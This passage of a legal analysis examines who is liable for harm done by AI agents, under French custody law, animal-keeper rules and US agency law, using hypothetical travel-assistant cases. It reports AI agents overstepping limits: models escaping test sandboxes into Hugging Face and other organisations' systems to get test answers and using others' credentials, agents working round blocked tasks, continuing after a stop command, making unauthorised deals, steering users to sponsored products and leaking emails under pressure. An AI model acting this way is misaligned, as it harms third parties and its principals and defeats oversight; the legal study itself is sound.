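Article 1242 of the French Civil Code sets a general rule that people are liable for damage done by things in their custody (*garde*). According to UNJF, a French-language provider of online law courses, the rule requires damage, a thing that caused it and a person who had custody of the thing. Animals come under a separate article, 1243, which works in the same way. To escape liability, the custodian has to show an outside cause, such as an event he could neither foresee nor resist, and proving that he was careful is not enough.

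The leading definition of custody comes from a case in which a thief took the car of a Dr Franck and killed a postman with it. In 1941 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that Franck was not the car's custodian, because he no longer had the use, direction or control of it. French custody therefore follows actual control much more closely than English keepership does. In England, the owner of a stolen tiger remains its keeper because he still owns it.

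French law has not settled whether software can be a "thing" under article 1242, and a reform that the justice ministry proposed in 2017 would have limited the rule to physical objects. Le Club des juristes (2024), a French legal think tank, thinks the article could apply to AI systems. It warns that a victim would have to show that the system was abnormal and played an active part in the damage, which is hard with a complex algorithm.

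Quebec's Civil Code makes a custodian liable for the "autonomous act" of a thing unless he proves he was not at fault. The phrase seems to fit AI agents, but *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes* quotes a writer who finds it difficult to treat machines that decide without human control as mere tools of their maker, operator or owner.

### Structure and behaviour

French courts can also divide custody of a single thing. In the *Oxygène liquide* case, a cylinder of oxygen exploded during delivery. The lower court treated the carrier as the custodian because the carrier was holding the cylinder. In 1956 the Cour de cassation quashed that decision, ruling that the judges should have asked whether the carrier had the power to supervise and control all the elements of the cylinder.

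This led to a distinction between custody of a thing's structure, which stays with the maker, and custody of its behaviour, which passes to whoever handles it. The maker is liable if a gas cylinder bursts because of something inside it, while the carrier is liable if a delivery man drops it on someone's foot. The courts have reserved this distinction for things with a force of their own, such as pressurised cylinders.

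An AI agent seems to have a force of its own, which is a reason to give the model provider custody of its structure and the user custody of its behaviour. This division works in extreme cases. If the consultant told the assistant to flood a hotel's booking system, the harm would come from her use of it. If she gave a clear instruction and the model invented a booking, the harm would come from the model's structure.

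Most failures are harder to classify because an AI agent's conduct depends on its model, its instructions, its tools and whatever it reads while working. A vague task, permission to send unlimited requests and a model that tends to keep trying may each be harmless alone but cause harm together. The division also leaves out the deployer, whose program carries out or blocks each action. It is also unclear which part of an AI system counts as its behaviour. Le Club des juristes describes a proposal that treats the algorithm as behaviour, which would divide liability between the hardware manufacturer and the software developer and give the user custody of neither part.

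The argument that the user controls the agent's behaviour is weak in any case. *UKJT consultation*, the law firm CMS's summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on AI harms, reports that the draft defined AI partly by the user's limited ability to control its output. Such a user has little of the direction or control that Franck lost.

A vehicle hired with its driver may be a better French precedent for an AI agent that runs on a company's server. Jourdain (2007) explains that the hire company keeps custody unless the customer gained the power to give the driver orders about the driving. On this reasoning, the consultant has only named a destination, and the travel firm has supplied the vehicle and driver. A user who approves every step comes closer to giving driving orders. French courts have sometimes accepted that the hire company and customer shared authority over the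 driver, then looked at whose orders were involved. That approach would suit an AI agent that takes instructions from both its deployer and its user, provided someone has kept a record of those instructions.

### How far the animal analogy goes

An AI agent is not an animal, so neither the American rule nor the 1971 Act applies to it directly. Someone who wants a court or legislature to create a similar rule for AI agents has to defend several premises, some stronger than others.

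The argument is that an AI agent, like a dog, does things nobody told it to do and cannot pay damages, so a person must. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, observes that comparisons to animals, products or slaves all end in a search for a human keeper, custodian or owner to hold liable. She would therefore drop the animal analogy and treat whoever controls the AI agent as its principal.

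The next premise is that somebody keeps the AI agent and can restrain it. No single company controls the whole booking assistant the way a person holding a lead controls a dog. A court could treat several companies as keepers, since an animal can have more than one, but a company that keeps one part of the agent may be unable to restrain the rest.

The argument also assumes that strict liability is fair. It seems fair for a wolf's keeper because few people need a wolf. People find dogs useful, which helps explain why the traditional rule doesn't hold a dog's keeper strictly liable until he knows the dog is dangerous. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts see AI as socially useful.

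Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability for some uses of AI through the American rule on abnormally dangerous activities, which courts have applied to nuclear energy. Judges weigh six factors, including how great the risk is, whether reasonable care could remove it and whether the activity is in common use. Common use counts against strict liability for AI tools, because so many people use them, and Henson would drop that factor. Her argument depends heavily on this change, and a court that kept the factor might well reject strict liability.

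The last premise is that the keeper knew about the danger. An obvious objection is that AI agents misbehave in new ways, and a keeper can say he did not know of a tendency that nobody had seen before. Someone who knows that his dog bites postmen, for example, does not know that it will open a gate and let out the sheep.

Arguably, the keeper of an AI agent needs to know only the class of misbehaviour. The keepers in *Mirvahedy* were liable without knowing what would frighten their horses or which road the horses would run to. Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, the burst reservoir case, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, as in negligence, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026).

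For AI agents, the known class might be exceeding their permissions when something blocks an assigned task. The Melbourne gym assistant did this when the gym's rules stopped it from booking early enough, and the PocketOS coding agent did it when its login details failed. The English Act's wording would help a claimant here because it covers characteristics that are normal only in particular circumstances. An AI agent that usually obeys its limits but looks for a way round them when it gets stuck resembles a calm horse that bolts when frightened.

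The reply works only if the class is fairly narrow. Knowing that dogs sometimes bite did not make a dog's keeper liable at common law, and knowing that AI agents sometimes do harm is no more informative. A sensible test would be whether the keeper can tell from the knowledge what to restrict. For example, a deployer who knows that AI agents look for ways round an obstacle knows to limit their passwords and network access.

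Under the rule Scherer describes, knowing that one dog bites does not count as knowledge about the next dog. Each new model might likewise be treated as a new animal, since successive models can behave quite differently. But copies of the same model have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so what one copy does is better evidence about the other copies than one dog's bite is about another dog.

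### AI agents that left their developers' tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during testing. No customer had set the tasks, so these cases show how the rules apply when no user shares control of the agent.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says it was internally testing its models' hacking ability without the safeguards it uses in public products. The models got out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. They also used login details for four accounts at other services. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat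 It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its models were responsible.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises without the usual safeguards in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. In the most serious case, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

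Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta disclosed a similar case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) adds that the agent was doing a health research task. If a customer had set that task, the case would fall in the same category as the Melbourne gym case, where a user shared control of the agent.

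Negligent entrustment does not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI had not handed its models to anyone. The British test comes closer, since the institute was running another organisation's model without safeguards. But the institute specialises in such tests, which makes it very unlike an unfit borrower such as a drunk driver.

OpenAI would easily meet the English definition of a keeper, because it owned the models and was running them itself. It would have remained their keeper after they got out, because nobody else had taken them over. Anthropic would also be a keeper, and Irregular might be too if a court decided that it possessed the AI agents running in its environment.

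The French rule would probably give the same result. OpenAI had the use of the models and directed them through the test. It may not have known for several days what they were doing, but Franck lost custody of his car because a thief had taken control of it, and no one took control of the models from OpenAI. A company that could stop its AI agents has not lost control of them merely by failing to watch them. OpenAI could hardly blame an outside cause either, because the trouble came from the models.

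It is less clear whether OpenAI knew of the danger. It was testing for hacking ability because it thought the models might have it, and it had left off safeguards that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, would have detected the incident as unsafe. These facts suggest that it knew, but it had also put the models in an isolated environment and evidently expected it to contain them.

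According to UK Human Rights Blog, OpenAI may not have been negligent under English law if it could not reasonably have spotted the weakness in its software, though later escapes would be harder to excuse. Under a keeper's liability, careful containment is no defence once the keeper knows about the danger. A well-built test environment could therefore defeat a negligence claim and still leave OpenAI liable as a keeper.

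Anthropic argues that its own cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values, because the models had reason to think they were in a simulation. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor, makes a similar point about OpenAI's AI agent in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026): "It was asked to do something, and it did it." This may be fair to the models, but it gives a keeper little help, just as the keeper of a trained guard dog that attacks the wrong person can't say he didn't know it attacked people.

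The courts may not settle any of this soon. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune. English judges would probably not create a new form of strict liability, according to UK Human Rights Blog, because victims could bring negligence claims over most of the reported incidents.

### Version (b): the assistant that keeps running

In version (b), the consultant thinks she has stopped the booking assistant, but it carries on and floods a hotel's booking system with requests. The hotel cannot recover from the travel firm for negligent entrustment, because the firm had no reason to think the consultant was an unsafe user and the hotel lost bookings but suffered no physical harm.

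If animal law applied by analogy, the consultant would not be the keeper, because she neither owns nor possesses the assistant. The program runs on the travel firm's server, so the firm is the most likely keeper. The hotel would then have to show that the firm knew of the danger. Singapore's general warning to businesses about floods of requests would not be enough, because the English Act requires that the particular keeper knew. The hotel's best evidence would be a record of the assistant continuing to run after an earlier stop command.

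Under French law, custody would depend on who had the use, direction and control of the assistant when the flood happened. Before she tried to stop the assistant, the consultant had the use of it and gave it some direction. Afterwards she was in much the same position as Franck, because she no longer controlled the thing doing the damage. The travel firm could still see the requests leaving its server and end the program, so it had custody. The firm might reply that she had only closed a window on her screen. That would help it little unless she still had real control afterwards, which depends partly on how the firm had designed the stop function.

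The result would change if she had installed the assistant on her own laptop. She would then own the machine and could switch it off, which would make her a plausible keeper and custodian. Under the French rule, her honest belief that the assistant had stopped would be no defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a comparable rule in criminal law, under which users would be strictly liable for commonly known risks. She would be liable under that rule only if people generally knew that an AI agent may keep running after its user tries to stop it.

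### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models on their own machines. The companies cannot see what those copies do, correct them or turn them off. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. If OpenAI had published the prototype's weights, it could have taken these steps only with its own copy.

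Once someone has downloaded a model, that person is the most likely to be responsible for it under the rules on keepers and custodians. The downloader uses, directs and controls the copy, and possesses the machine it runs on. The provider may still own the copyright, but that doesn't make it the owner of the copy, just as an author doesn't own every reader's copy of a book. A forum proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would reach a similar result by making anyone who deploys a model liable for its acts as if that person had done them. Axios describes a harder case, in which a business builds an AI agent on an open model and runs it in a cloud company's data centre. The cloud company possesses the machine, but the business directs the agent.

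If an AI agent copied itself onto a stranger's server, a court that followed the English rule on escaped animals could leave liability with the agent's last keeper. The stranger would not have chosen to take the copy and might not know it was there.

Custody of the structure is the one French idea that might still make the provider responsible. Like the provider, the maker of the oxygen cylinder had no actual control when the cylinder exploded. But the carrier could not change the cylinder's contents, whereas a downloader can retrain a model and remove its safeguards. The provider's custody would therefore be easiest to defend when the downloader had left the model unchanged, though even then the downloader would have chosen the model's tools and task.

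Negligent entrustment suits published weights better in one way, because it concerns the handover and does not require control afterwards. But the provider is supplying everyone at once. The Restatement's commentary extends the rule to recipients from a class that is notoriously incompetent to use the thing, such as small children with guns, but the general public is not such a class. A victim would do better with an ordinary negligence claim that the provider should not have published the weights, or should have tested the model more thoroughly first.

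That claim would also address a provider's incentive to reduce its liability by publishing its model's weights. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can stop it, and so can still be liable as its keeper or custodian. If it publishes the weights, it gives up that power and much of the liability with it. A court could avoid rewarding this by judging the provider on the control it had just before publication, when it could still have withheld the weights.

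## Agency: when an AI agent's promises and payments bind the user

An AI agent can cost its user money without damaging anything. In version (c), the booking assistant commits the consultant to a $9,000 package although she set a limit of $1,500, and the seller expects her to pay. Agency law determines whether she has to. Shipowners, employers and property buyers have relied on this law for centuries because they could not make every deal in person, and much of it concerns agents who agreed to more than they should have.

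### How an agency relationship forms

American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under section 1.01, an agency relationship exists when the principal indicates that she wants another person to act on her behalf, that person agrees, and she has the right to control what he does.

Two people can create a legal agency without signing anything or using the word "agent". If a woman asks her brother to sell her car and he agrees, he is her legal agent, and she can tell him to hold out for a better offer. A dealer who buys the car from her and resells it is not her legal agent, because he is trading for himself and she has no say in the resale.

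A principal can have the right to control a legal agent without supervising him closely. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Partly for this reason, the relationship is fiduciary: the legal agent must put the principal's interests ahead of his own, including in situations her instructions don't cover.

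### Authority and ratification

A legal agent can bind the principal if he has actual authority. He has it when he reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that she wants him to take a particular step. Instructions always leave gaps, so actual authority also covers whatever the task reasonably requires.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document overnight for up to $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. He may pick the courier if the postal service has been unreliable. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

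Apparent authority protects the person on the other side of the deal, who cannot see the principal's private instructions. It exists when that person reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the legal agent has authority. In an example adapted from Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a bar owner puts a manager in charge of the drinks menu but privately forbids her to spend more than $500 with a new supplier. If she orders $800 of non-alcoholic spirits, the owner probably has to pay, because he gave her a job that normally includes placing such orders. Her own assurance to the supplier that she had permission would not be enough.

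A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards. This is called ratification, and it binds her to the deal as if the legal agent had had authority from the start. She can ratify through conduct, for example by keeping goods she could have sent back. She must know the important facts, and she must accept the whole deal or none of it, so she can't keep a hotel room and reject the price.

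If the legal agent had no authority to make a deal and the principal did not ratify it, the principal owes nothing. The legal agent, however, generally owes the other side damages, because he implied he had authority when he made the deal.

### Why the software cannot be the legal agent

An AI agent can't legally take the place of the brother selling the car, because under section 1.04 of the Restatement only a person can be a principal or legal agent. "Person" includes humans, companies, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations, and software can't do either. Riedl and Desai also point out that software can't consent to the relationship, whereas a human legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control.

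Consent matters because it makes the legal agent answerable. A broker who ignores her instructions may lose her commission, her savings and her licence. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that liability cannot deter an AI agent because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. The test for actual authority would also be hard to apply to an AI agent, since it depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed. Kolt notes that researchers still do not know how to establish what an AI agent "knows".

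If a court ignored these problems, the consultant could refuse the package unless the seller proved apparent authority, because she had limited the assistant to $1,500. But whichever of them lost that dispute would be left with a claim against a program with no money.

An earlier version of *Agents Aren't Agents* (Cheong and colleagues, 2026) considers whether the AI agent could instead be a subagent, someone a legal agent appoints to help with the work. The travel firm would then be the consultant's legal agent, and the assistant would be the firm's subagent. The paper rejects this because a subagent must answer personally to the principal, here the consultant, and put her interests ahead of those of whoever appointed it. An AI agent has no means of meeting a liability, and developers' instructions usually override the user's for safety reasons.

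### The AI agent as the user's tool

American legislatures chose a different approach before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. In their comments, the drafters describe it as a tool, and say that a tool's user is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

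Section 14 of the UETA covers contracts made by programs called electronic agents. The West Virginia Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also allows an electronic agent to make a contract with a human.

Section 9 addresses whose contract it is. An electronic record belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments treat the acts of that person's electronic agent as the person's own. New York relies partly on a narrower federal statute, the E-SIGN Act. The Act prevents a court from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would have to pay.

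The tool approach is hard on users because a tool has no authority, so a user can't argue that it exceeded its authority. The consultant's $1,500 limit was an instruction to her own software, and the seller never saw it. Contract law mostly judges agreement by what each side could observe, so her limit helps her no more than a private budget would help a buyer who typed an extra zero. The Restatement's comments similarly put the user of a program that malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

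The UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a traveller using an airline's booking program orders 100 tickets instead of ten, and the program gives him no chance to correct the number. He can cancel if he reports the error promptly, returns what he received and has not benefited from it. The rule probably doesn't help the consultant, because her own assistant made the error.

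She could also rely on the general law of mistake, which may release one side if the other had reason to know of the mistake. When programs make the deal, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a currency exchange led a trader's program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for the trader. It looked at what the programmer had known and concluded that he had not set out to exploit a mistake.

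The court stressed that the programs in that case were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Its approach is harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody wrote the rule that led to the purchase. The UETA's drafters foresaw programs that could learn and change their own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them. A user could argue that such a program is too independent to be her tool, but she, not the seller, chose to use it, which weakens her argument.

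### The deployer as legal agent

Unlike the assistant, the travel firm is a legal person, so it can agree to act for the consultant and can pay damages. Stern and Greenwood think that a company operating a buying assistant may be its customer's legal agent, using the software to do the job. A court would look at the terms the customer accepted and how she set up the assistant.

*Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of an invented literary agency, LitAI, that sends AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent and would be fully responsible for what its software does. By contrast, someone who books a flight through an airline's own AI agent is only the airline's customer, because the software acts for the airline. The consultant's travel firm resembles LitAI if it searches the market for her, but it resembles the airline if it sells its own packages.

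The nearest American ruling is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants. He got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday for discrimination under federal statutes that cover employers and their agents.

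In July 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss Mobley's claim against Workday. The judge reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent, even though software did the work, if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward, as Mobley alleged. The judge distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or an email program, because employers do not delegate hiring decisions to those tools.

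The ruling supports treating the company behind the software as the legal agent, but it helps the consultant only to a limited extent. The judge decided only whether the claim could go ahead, and was interpreting statutes meant to stop employers from avoiding their duties by delegating them. Mobley was an outsider suing Workday for a wrong. The consultant is in the same position as the employers who bought the service, and none of them was trying to escape a contract that Workday's software had made.

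Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, doubt that the common law will treat developers and deployers as their users' legal agents. They think the principal must directly control what the legal agent does. This seems too strict, since section 1.01 requires only a right to control, and people who hire a stockbroker do not supervise her telephone calls. The consultant can set the task, change the budget and cancel the trip. But she cannot tell the firm which model to use or how to configure it, and a court might decide that the firm is simply selling her a service.

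When a travel firm runs an AI assistant for a customer, the UETA does not prevent a court from treating the software as the firm's tool and the firm as the customer's legal agent. The act's drafters had in mind businesses such as an online bookseller that uses a program to process its orders, where it was obvious whose tool the program was. It is less obvious with the travel assistant, because both the firm and the customer are using it.

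This would protect the consultant better than treating the assistant as her own tool. If the firm had neither actual nor apparent authority to buy the package, she could refuse to pay, and the seller could claim against the firm. If the firm had only apparent authority, she would have to pay the seller but could recover her loss from the firm. In both cases the firm would bear the loss, unless it had gone out of business or its terms limited her claim.

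According to Stern and Greenwood, some companies already describe themselves as the customer's agent in their terms of service. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, because a legal agent's duties are demanding. Courts look at the actual relationship, so the label does not settle whether a company is an agent. But companies can still use their terms to cap damages, send disputes to arbitration and narrow the duties they owe. Customers also have reason to read carefully any terms that call the company their agent, because those terms may give it authority to bind them.

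### The Davos sponsorship

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* report on the $31,000 Davos sponsorship, identifies the user as Sebastian Heyneman, who ran a tiny startup in San Francisco. His AI agent, built on Shortwave's product Tasklet, texted people connected with the event and, against Heyneman's original instructions, made the deal after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland.

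Swiss law may well have governed the deal, but the American rules show what a dispute would involve. If the AI agent was Heyneman's tool, he was probably bound, because its messages counted as his own. He could have argued that the businessman had reason to suspect a mistake. That argument would have depended on the messages and on whether companies as small as Heyneman's commonly bought sponsorships at that price.

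If Shortwave was Heyneman's legal agent, it would have had no actual authority to buy a sponsorship that he had ruled out. Even if he had said nothing about money, a request to arrange a talk does not obviously include permission to spend $31,000. The businessman would then have needed to show apparent authority based on something Heyneman had done, such as letting the software write from his accounts. The software's own messages saying it represented him would not have counted.

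Apparent authority would fit badly if the businessman thought he was texting Heyneman himself, because he would not have been relying on anyone's authority to act for Heyneman. A court might still hold Heyneman to messages he had allowed software to send in his name. Riedl and Desai consider disclosure a neglected part of AI agent design, because people need to know whom an agent is acting for when they decide whether to make a deal. Here, disclosure would also have prompted the businessman to check.

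Heyneman does not appear to have ratified the deal by eventually paying nearly €4,000. He appears to have bought attendance at a much lower price, and a principal cannot ratify only part of a deal. Using the sponsorship, for example by displaying his company's logo as a sponsor, would have been much riskier. Relying only on his lack of money would also have been much riskier, because someone who says he can't afford a bill may seem to accept that he owes it. A principal who wants to reject a deal should say that he never authorised it.

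The organisers controlled who got in, so they did not need to win any of these arguments. Shortwave's founder, Andrew Lee, recommends letting a bot draft emails but having it check with the user before sending any. That check would have prevented the dispute.

### Version (c): the $9,000 package

The consultant has a clearer case than Heyneman on the facts, because she set a maximum. If she had asked for a trip costing "around $1,500", a legal agent might reasonably have spent $1,600 when the cheaper hotels were full. But a legal agent could not reasonably read "at most $1,500" as permission to spend $9,000. So if the travel firm was her legal agent, it had no actual authority to spend that much.

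The seller would argue that she created apparent authority by giving the firm her card and her mailbox. A human travel agent who telephones a hotel with a client's name and card details will normally seem to have permission to book. The argument is weaker if the assistant sent the seller her original request, including the limit, because the seller could see that the price was above it. It is also uncertain how the test applies if the seller's website accepted the order automatically, because apparent authority depends on a reasonable belief and nobody at the seller formed one about this purchase. A court might answer that the seller reasonably trusts every order that comes with valid card details.

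What she does next can also bind her. If she rejects the package as soon as she sees the confirmation, she has not ratified it, but she probably has if she knows the price and takes the trip anyway. Long silence can amount to ratification when a reasonable person would have objected.

If the seller can hold her to the deal through apparent authority, she can claim her loss from the firm. Her claim would start from the $7,500 above her limit, though the firm might argue that the more expensive trip was worth more to her.

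The limit protects her much less if the assistant was her tool. She would probably owe the seller $9,000, unless the seller had reason to know about the mistake or its terms allowed her to cancel. She could still sue the travel firm, in contract or negligence, for supplying a booking service that exceeded her budget, but the firm's terms might cap that claim at the price of a subscription.

### When the card has already paid

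The seller may have taken the money before the consultant wakes up. Whether her bank must refund her is a separate question from whether the contract binds her, and the UETA leaves payment systems to other law.

The main American rule for debit cards and transfers from a consumer's bank account is in a federal regulation, 12 CFR 1005.2(m). A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The regulation limits the consumer's loss from unauthorised payments, often to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days.

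The definition excludes payments by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device" (a card, code or other means of reaching the account), an exception that matters greatly for AI agents. Under the official commentary, the exception applies even when that person exceeds the consumer's permission. If a man lends his debit card to a colleague to buy lunch and the colleague buys a television, the lender bears the loss. The exception protects the bank until the lender tells it that the colleague's payments are no longer authorised.

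A user who enters her debit card details into an AI agent will probably fall within the exception. The regulation uses the word "person", which does not include software, but this makes little difference. If the deployer made the payment, the exception applies because she had given the deployer her card details. If the software was only her tool, she made the payment herself, so it was not unauthorised. Either way, her spending limit is irrelevant to the bank, so it protects her only if the card or the account enforces it.

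She has a better argument if she never gave the AI agent the card and it found a saved card number in her files, as the PocketOS coding agent found its token. Prompt injection is harder to classify. A consumer does not count as having given her card to someone who obtains it by fraud, but in a prompt injection the attacker may never obtain the card, because the agent uses it for him.

Credit cards follow a different rule, which depends on agency law. A cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, and use is unauthorised only if the user of the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The limit also covers business cards, which may matter to the consultant, whereas the debit rule covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes.

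Even so, a cardholder who hands over a card willingly may lose. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man gave his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the bill came to about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court made the cardholder pay because he had voluntarily let the associate use the card. The consultant also gave her assistant her card willingly, though it exceeded its limit by a smaller proportion.

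### Loyalty within the limit

A user can also lose money on a purchase that stays within her budget. Riedl and Desai imagine someone who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

A human legal agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. An agent may not take a secret profit from the job, help the other side of the deal or use the principal's confidential information for personal benefit. Because of this duty, the principal does not have to forbid each of these in advance.

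In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for engineering methods that fit, rather than apply these rules directly to software. To keep an AI agent within its authority, they rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs send each other requests. A seller's API can reject requests it was not built to accept. Desai and Riedl also rely on training models to avoid harmful acts. They found no real equivalent of loyalty in computer science and want developers to add it to that training.

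This is a useful way to decide what a good AI agent should do, but it helps the user of a bad one less. A training goal gives her no legal claim, and the company that would have to train the assistant to be loyal may be the one earning the commission.

Kolt explains why users cannot easily protect themselves. Before handing over a task, they know little about what an AI agent does well, and afterwards they may be unable to tell whether it did the job properly. Vague instructions make this worse. Someone who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has not said which products it may sell or how it may advertise them. Principals have never been able to monitor everything, because monitoring costs too much or takes expertise they lack. AI agents make it harder because they make many decisions very quickly, and people cannot interpret those decisions.

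Loyalty would not solve all of these problems. Kolt observes that human legal agents often fail because their interests differ from the principal's, while AI agents often fail because they are not competent at the task. The Davos sponsorship may be an example of incompetence, since nothing in the report suggests that Shortwave gained from it, and even a loyal assistant could have misread what Heyneman wanted.

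There is some evidence that disloyalty is a practical problem, though. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from users. Some even promoted payday loans when told to in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployer writes.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would make developers and deployers fiduciaries by statute, because they do not expect the common law to do it. The duty would apply only when an AI agent acts for a user, and only to the task she delegated, starting with fields such as health care and finance. The companies would have four obligations:

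- They would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the AI agent's choices.
- They would not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use the data they collect only for the user's task, unless she gave informed consent to something else.
- They would obtain her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

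They argue that disclosure alone would be too weak, because a user who never sees the rejected options cannot judge whether a commission affected the choice. They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since each user loses little and may not notice. A typical case would be a travel assistant that books a partner's hotel for $30 more than a better one. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would ban some of this conduct and have providers register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

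Cheong and colleagues raise a problem for any such duty. Agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the one that built the product and the suppliers of its tools. The user has no contract with most of them and can't see what each contributed. Strangers can also influence the agent. In one study Cheong and colleagues cite, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner claimed the request was urgent.

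They also think that complete loyalty to the user would be dangerous, because an AI agent that put her wishes above everything would ignore its safety rules. This objection is weaker against a duty modelled on agency law, because a human agent need not obey unlawful instructions. For example, a travel firm can refuse to help a customer commit fraud and still choose a hotel that serves her interests.

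A more serious objection is that control is spread across several companies, which counts particularly against making every company in the chain responsible for every conflict of interest. A model provider may not know that the travel firm earns a commission from one hotel group, but the travel firm does, and it has a contract with the consultant. Agency law also makes a legal agent responsible to the principal for the subagents it appoints, so the firm might not avoid its duty by passing the work on. A statute could therefore impose a duty of loyalty on the deployer for the whole product, and make the model provider responsible for any bias it introduced itself, such as by training the model to favour its own shop.

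## Agency: who answers for wrongs an AI agent commits against others

Agency law also determines who pays when someone working for another person hurts a stranger. If a courier knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist wants to know whether the company that sent him has to pay, not which contracts he could sign. The hotel that the booking assistant falsely accuses in version (d) is in a similar position, since it has no contract with the consultant, the travel firm or the model provider.

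### Employees and independent contractors

American courts hold principals vicariously liable mainly for the wrongs of their employees. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee is a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work. Someone who agrees to produce a result and chooses the means is an independent contractor, and whoever hires him is generally not liable for his torts. A restaurant can tell its delivery driver which roads to use, so it is liable if he runs somebody over. A family can tell a removal company where to put the piano but not how to drive the lorry, so the family is generally not liable if the lorry hits someone.

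As in agency law generally, the right to control someone's work is enough to make them an employee, even if the employer does not exercise it. An airline's managers do not direct a pilot during a landing, but she is an employee because they can set the rules she flies by and discipline her for breaking them.

Someone who hires a contractor can still be liable in negligence for choosing one who is obviously incompetent. The hirer also remains responsible for some especially dangerous work, such as blasting, even when the contractor does it.

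Vicarious liability also requires that the worker committed a wrong. Software cannot commit a tort because it owes nobody a duty. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, compare this to harm done by animals, where the victim sues the owner or keeper, not the animal. A court can therefore apply the employment rules to an AI agent only by analogy, asking what liability would follow if a person had done the same thing.

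### Detours and frolics

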